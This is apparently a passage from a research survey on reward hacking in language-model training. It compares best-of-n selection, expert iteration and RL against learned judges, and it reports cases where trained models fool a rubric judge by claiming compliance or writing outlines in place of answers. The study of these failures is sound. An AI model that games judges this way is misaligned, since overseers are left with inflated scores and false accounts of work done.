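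Because so many safeguards were in place at once, that figure doesn't show how much the mid-training examples contributed. It also excludes hacks that the audits missed. Each RL step used about 25,000 rollouts, so even a rate just under 2 per cent could mean nearly 500 confirmed hacks per step. Confirmed hacks received no reward, but undetected ones could have.

A search found no reports from other developers that give hack rates before and after each training stage. These rates would show whether a model learned to hack before RL or during it. For a developer who filters a model's own samples, the most useful number would be the percentage of hacks among the samples that pass the filter, just before fine-tuning. The developer could estimate it by checking a few hundred of those samples by hand. If 1.2 per cent were hacks, as in the Countdown-Code traces, a random sample of 300 would have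 about a 97 per cent chance of containing at least one.

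## Learned judges and reward models

A test suite accepts or rejects an answer, but a reward model or language-model judge usually scores it, and developers often train on the highest-scoring sample. Some sample always scores highest, even when all of them are good enough, so selection can keep favouring answers that the judge overrates long after it has stopped improving their quality.

### Why selection doesn't run out

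If a model fits its training data exactly, repeated filtering with a pass/fail verifier has no further effect once every output passes. Suppose a developer instead draws $n$ answers to a prompt, keeps the highest-scoring one and trains the model to fit the kept answers exactly. If a fraction $F$ of the starting model's answers score below some level, the kept answer scores below that level with probability $F^n$ after one round, $F^{n^2}$ after two and $F^{n^k}$ after $k$. Three rounds with 16 samples each therefore select as strongly as one round that keeps the best of 4,096.

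Suppose the judge overrates a phrase so much that any answer containing it beats every answer without it, and 0.1 per cent of a model's answers contain it. Under these assumptions, the share of answers with the phrase rises to 1.6 per cent after one round, 23 per cent after two and 98 per cent after three. A fixed threshold, such as the 0.9 that McKee-Reid and colleagues required of sycophantic answers, would restore a stopping point.

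Selection also rewards ordinary noise in the scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe a simple case in which the judge's score equals the true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed. The share of any gain in score that represents real quality is then

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

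If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers raises quality by 1.58 points on average and the error by 0.39. Suppose training later makes all the answers similarly good, so that the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.25 while that of the error stays at 0.5. The same selection then raises quality by only 0.20 points and the error by 0.79.

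Online RL has the same problem. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so an answer that scores 0.92 when the other seven score 0.90 gets the same advantage as the only passing answer in a group of eight, even though the 0.02 difference may be entirely judge error.

### Best-of-n and RL against one reward model

Gao and colleagues ran the foundational comparison of selection and RL as ways to optimise against a learned reward. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at the scale needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences. They then optimised answers against a proxy and used the gold model to measure whether the answers had improved.

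The experiments used two optimisation methods. Best-of-n drew $n$ answers from a fixed model and kept the one with the highest proxy score. The RL method trained the model with PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs. Under both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as optimisation continued.

With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

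$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha' - \beta' \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. In both formulas, the $\alpha$ term describes the early gain and the $\beta$ term the later loss. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the peak's KL divergence. The RL curve falls more gradually relative to its peak and returns to the starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The RL formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably doesn't hold for very small $d$.

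For best-of-n, the divergence follows directly from the number of samples:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

That gives 1.8 for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using results for up to 1,000 samples and then tested it on up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold scores well.

Whether best-of-n or RL over-optimises sooner depends on how they are compared. At equal KL divergence, best-of-n both improves and over-optimises sooner, because RL needs much more divergence for the same effect. At equal proxy score, the two look much more alike. RL starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but it eventually reaches a higher gold score than best-of-n.

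Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. Training can change a model's outputs in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward score. A small, well-aimed change can also affect the scores a lot while adding little divergence. This weakens the case for comparing filtered self-imitation and online RL at checkpoints of equal divergence. RL could look safer in such a comparison simply because more of its divergence comes from changes unrelated to the reward.

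Best-of-n selects an answer each time and never retrains the model, so it also isn't filtered self-imitation. Real fine-tuning falls well short of fitting the selected answers exactly. If it did fit them exactly, one round would reproduce the best-of-n results, and four rounds with 16 samples each would be equivalent to picking the best of 65,536 samples, slightly more than the largest number Gao and colleagues tested.

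### What moves the peak

The gold score would never fall as the proxy score rose if the judge's only flaw were independent, normally distributed noise. It did fall, and Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to how the reward model scores answers unlike those in its training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the model learns to give them higher scores, even where extra length no longer helps.

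Larger reward models and more preference data reduced over-optimisation. Making the trained model larger had little effect, since the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score that RL achieved at a given divergence, so its effect was similar to stopping early, though this result may depend on the training settings.

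Gao and colleagues also calculated the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh labels during RL. If the total distance $d$ is split equally among $k$ reward models and the constants stay the same, the final gold score rises by $\beta' d \log k$. Expert iteration similarly refreshes the samples but normally keeps the same judge, so it wouldn't get this benefit.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for the online RL curve also fits methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model. It measured quality by GPT-4's preferences, and the formula had half the error of a simpler quadratic fit.

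More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can optimise against a judge trained on a given amount of data. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, they found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}.$$

Their theoretical upper limit applies to any way of choosing answers, including both selection and RL. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, further optimisation can't bring more real improvement and risks exploiting the judge. Ignoring constants, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the limit by only about 9 per cent. The formula closely fitted their experiments, which used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion. They tested both best-of-n and a method that reweights the starting model's outputs.

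### RAFT and PPO

Three studies from 2023 compared retraining on selected samples with online RL. They used models far weaker than today's, but they are still relevant to whether a model fine-tuned on samples selected by a judge learns as much of the judge's error as those samples contain.

Gulcehre and colleagues introduced ReST for machine translation. *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024) explains that the model generates a large set of translations, which the developer then reuses for several rounds of improvement. It reports that ReST improved translations on two benchmarks, according to both automatic metrics and human raters, which shows that self-training on a learned reward can bring real gains. To compare over-optimisation, one would also need human ratings for an online RL model with a similar reward-model score.

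Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) report both kinds of measure in *RAFT*. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on conversations from a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, and trained a separate reward model on people's preferences between answers. In each round of RAFT, they sampled several answers to each of 2,048 prompts, kept the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, and trained the model on those answers for two epochs. For comparison, they trained the same starting model with PPO.

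The table shows the reward-model score and the perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts answers that people preferred. Lower perplexity is better.

| Training | Reward-model score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.77 | 3.78 |
| PPO, KL penalty 0.1 | 2.08 | 4.16 |
| PPO, KL penalty 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.47 |
| RAFT, best of 8 | 2.14 | 3.92 |
| RAFT, best of 32 | 2.29 | 4.03 |

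At nearly the same reward-model score, RAFT with eight samples had much lower perplexity than PPO with the weaker penalty. Dong and colleagues found this advantage only at scores above about 1.85, and they note that PPO may do better when a developer wants to change the model only slightly.

Seven people also compared answers to 100 prompts. They preferred RAFT with 32 samples on 66 prompts and PPO with the stronger penalty on 14, with 20 ties. Against PPO with the weaker penalty, RAFT won 44 to 32, a difference that could easily be chance. The human preferences therefore matched the reward model's ranking of the methods, and the study contains no clear case of a score rising while quality fell.

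Apart from their algorithms, the arms also differed in which weights they trained. RAFT updated all the model's weights, while PPO trained small add-on matrices because of memory limits. RAFT with 32 samples drew about 65,000 answers per round and converged in 10 to 12 rounds, for a total of roughly 700,000 answers.

Fine-tuning fell far short of an exact fit in those rounds. Choosing the best of 32 answers from the starting model gave an average score of 3.43, but the model trained for all those rounds reached 2.29. With an exact fit, it would have matched 3.43 after one round and then kept improving. If fine-tuning teaches a model the judge's errors as incompletely as it teaches the judge's preferences in general, the takeover in the earlier example would take far more than three rounds. However, a short phrase may be easier to learn than how to write generally better answers.

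### Expert iteration and PPO in AlpacaFarm

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found the opposite ranking. They started from an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B and trained reward models on preferences from either people or 13 simulated annotators. Their expert iteration used only one round, which trained the model on the best of many answers to each instruction. The table gives the percentage of answers that annotators preferred to those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. In each column, the same kind of annotator supplied the training preferences and judged the results.

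| Method | Simulated annotators | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Best of 1,024, no retraining | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |

Each figure has an uncertainty of about 1.7 points. According to the human annotators, PPO gained almost 11 points over the starting model, while expert iteration gained 1.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Here too, fine-tuning on selected answers helped less than selecting the answers directly.

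Dubois and colleagues plotted the reward-model scores instead of tabulating them. As they trained PPO for longer, or increased the number of samples for best-of-n and expert iteration, annotators' preference for the answers rose with the reward-model score at first and then fell. This happened with both human preferences and the simulated panel, but not when GPT-4 supplied all the preferences with a single prompt. GPT-4 was more consistent than people, and Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent human labels produce a worse reward model, which training can exploit.

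A win with human annotators is only partly independent evidence of quality. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised the average length from the starting model's 278 characters to 570, and PPO also made answers much longer. Both people and simulated annotators tended to prefer longer answers, so some of the improvement may reflect a bias shared by the reward model and the people.

Another test in *AlpacaFarm* found a larger gap between a judge and people. Dubois and colleagues asked people to rate the best PPO model they had trained on the simulated panel's preferences. The simulated annotators had preferred the PPO model to the starting model by about 10 percentage points, but people preferred its answers to Davinci003's only 43 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the starting model. A PPO model trained on the more consistent GPT-4 preferences reached 50 per cent.

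The number of rounds may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. RAFT repeated selection at least ten times, while AlpacaFarm's expert iteration did it once. The memory limits also put PPO at a disadvantage in the RAFT study. Neither study supports a general ranking. AlpacaFarm's result does agree with the counting experiment, where a single round of filtering also changed the model much less than online RL did.

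### Rare errors in a good judge

A judge can be accurate on typical answers and still be unsafe to train against. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model that gives a bad answer with small probability and a good one otherwise. The judge gives good answers their true reward of 0, but it gives bad answers a positive score when their true reward is −1.

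Suppose bad answers occur 0.1 per cent of the time and the judge gives them a score of 1. The judge's average squared error on the starting model's outputs is only 0.004. Yet fully optimized RL with a KL penalty weight of 0.1 would multiply the odds of a bad answer by about 22,000, making 96 per cent of answers bad. One round of best-of-$n$ can't make any output more than $n$ times as common, so best-of-16 would raise bad answers to at most 1.6 per cent, though this limit doesn't hold over repeated rounds.

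In the same example, a developer would be more likely to find the judge's errors by examining answers that the judge had selected than by sampling at random. A random sample of 300 answers from the starting model would have a 26 per cent chance of containing a bad one, compared with 99 per cent for 300 answers that had each won a best-of-16 selection.

Dandapanthula and colleagues extend this idea by sampling answers from a model already optimised against the judge, giving extra weight to its rarer outputs, and having experts label those answers. The developer uses the labels to correct the judge before final training. In experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, correcting the judge with these labels reduced reward hacking, but correcting it using the original model's answers did not.

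Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, also used selection to find a judge's weaknesses. They repeatedly picked the answers a reward model scored highest, and trained the model to score those answers lower relative to ordinary ones while still predicting the original human preferences. On a summarisation task, this raised the win rate of best-of-n answers against human-written summaries from 32.0 to 39.2 per cent.

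PPO also performed well against the corrected reward model, without a KL penalty and despite moving far from the starting distribution. The correction had used only best-of-n selection, so this result suggests that selection and PPO exploit some of the same errors. The result is also further evidence that a large KL divergence doesn't by itself mean that a model is hacking.

### Claims of compliance under a language-model judge

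Many developers now use a language model to grade answers against a written rubric. *OPD Before RL* shows how training against such a judge can go wrong. Qwen2.5 models answered science questions, and Qwen3-32B decided which of the rubric's criteria each answer met. The experiment compared two ways of preparing a model for the same kind of RL.

In one arm, a larger teacher model wrote answers with access to the rubric, and the student imitated them. In the other arm, which used on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers without the rubric. The teacher, which had the rubric, supplied probabilities for each next token, and the student learned to match them.

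During the RL that followed, the student that had imitated the teacher's answers increasingly wrote that it had done the work instead of doing it. When asked to derive a formula from statistical physics, it wrote that it had given a complete derivation and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this response full marks, but gave only 0.648 to the student from the distillation arm, which wrote out actual formulas for the same question.

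After 600 steps of RL, the researchers searched for such claims by keyword and had the same judge regrade the flagged responses. They told the judge to quote supporting text and give no credit for claims alone. They also removed credit when the quotation was missing or was only a heading.

| Preparation before RL | Responses flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's answers | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
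| On-policy distillation | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

The fall from 0.830 to 0.404 is an average over all the responses. Only the flagged three quarters were regraded, so those lost about 0.57 points each on average. Any hacks that the keyword search missed kept their original scores, so the second student's small loss doesn't rule out other ways of fooling the judge.

The size of the gap also varied. On a separate test set, GPT-4o-mini graded every response under similarly strict instructions. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 0.815 after imitation and RL, and 0.829 after distillation and RL. The collapse may therefore depend on the run, checkpoint or judge.

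The teacher's instructions could have encouraged the claims, because they told it to maximise its rubric score. In a separate run, the researchers asked it only to write a complete answer. The student that imitated those answers learned a different trick, which was to write an outline of what an answer should contain. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it listed the points to explain and the example to provide, but gave neither the explanation nor the example, and still received full marks. By step 896, a simple rule flagged 42.6 per cent of responses as outlines, although some could have been legitimate advice. Regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

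Both students went through RL, and neither had trained on a filtered set of its own answers, so these results compare starting points for RL rather than filtered self-imitation with RL. The difference between the students may come from who wrote the training text, since only one learned to reproduce complete answers written by a teacher that had seen the rubric.

A side experiment on health questions did filter the answers. The teacher wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained students on the four that the judge scored highest, the four it scored lowest or four chosen at random. Students trained on the highest-scoring answers had a small advantage at first, but after 300 steps of RL their rubric scores were about the same as those of students trained on the lowest-scoring answers. The students were still imitating the teacher's answers instead of their own, and the experiment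 compared rubric scores, not hacking.

The main experiment does suggest what responses a filter would have had to choose from if the developer had applied one during RL. By step 600, in the arm that had imitated the teacher's answers, all eight responses received full marks on 41.2 per cent of prompts, so the rubric score gave RL no signal to favour one of those responses over another. A filter that kept the top-scoring answer would still have selected one from each group for training. Three quarters of all responses claimed compliance, so many of the selected ones probably would have too.
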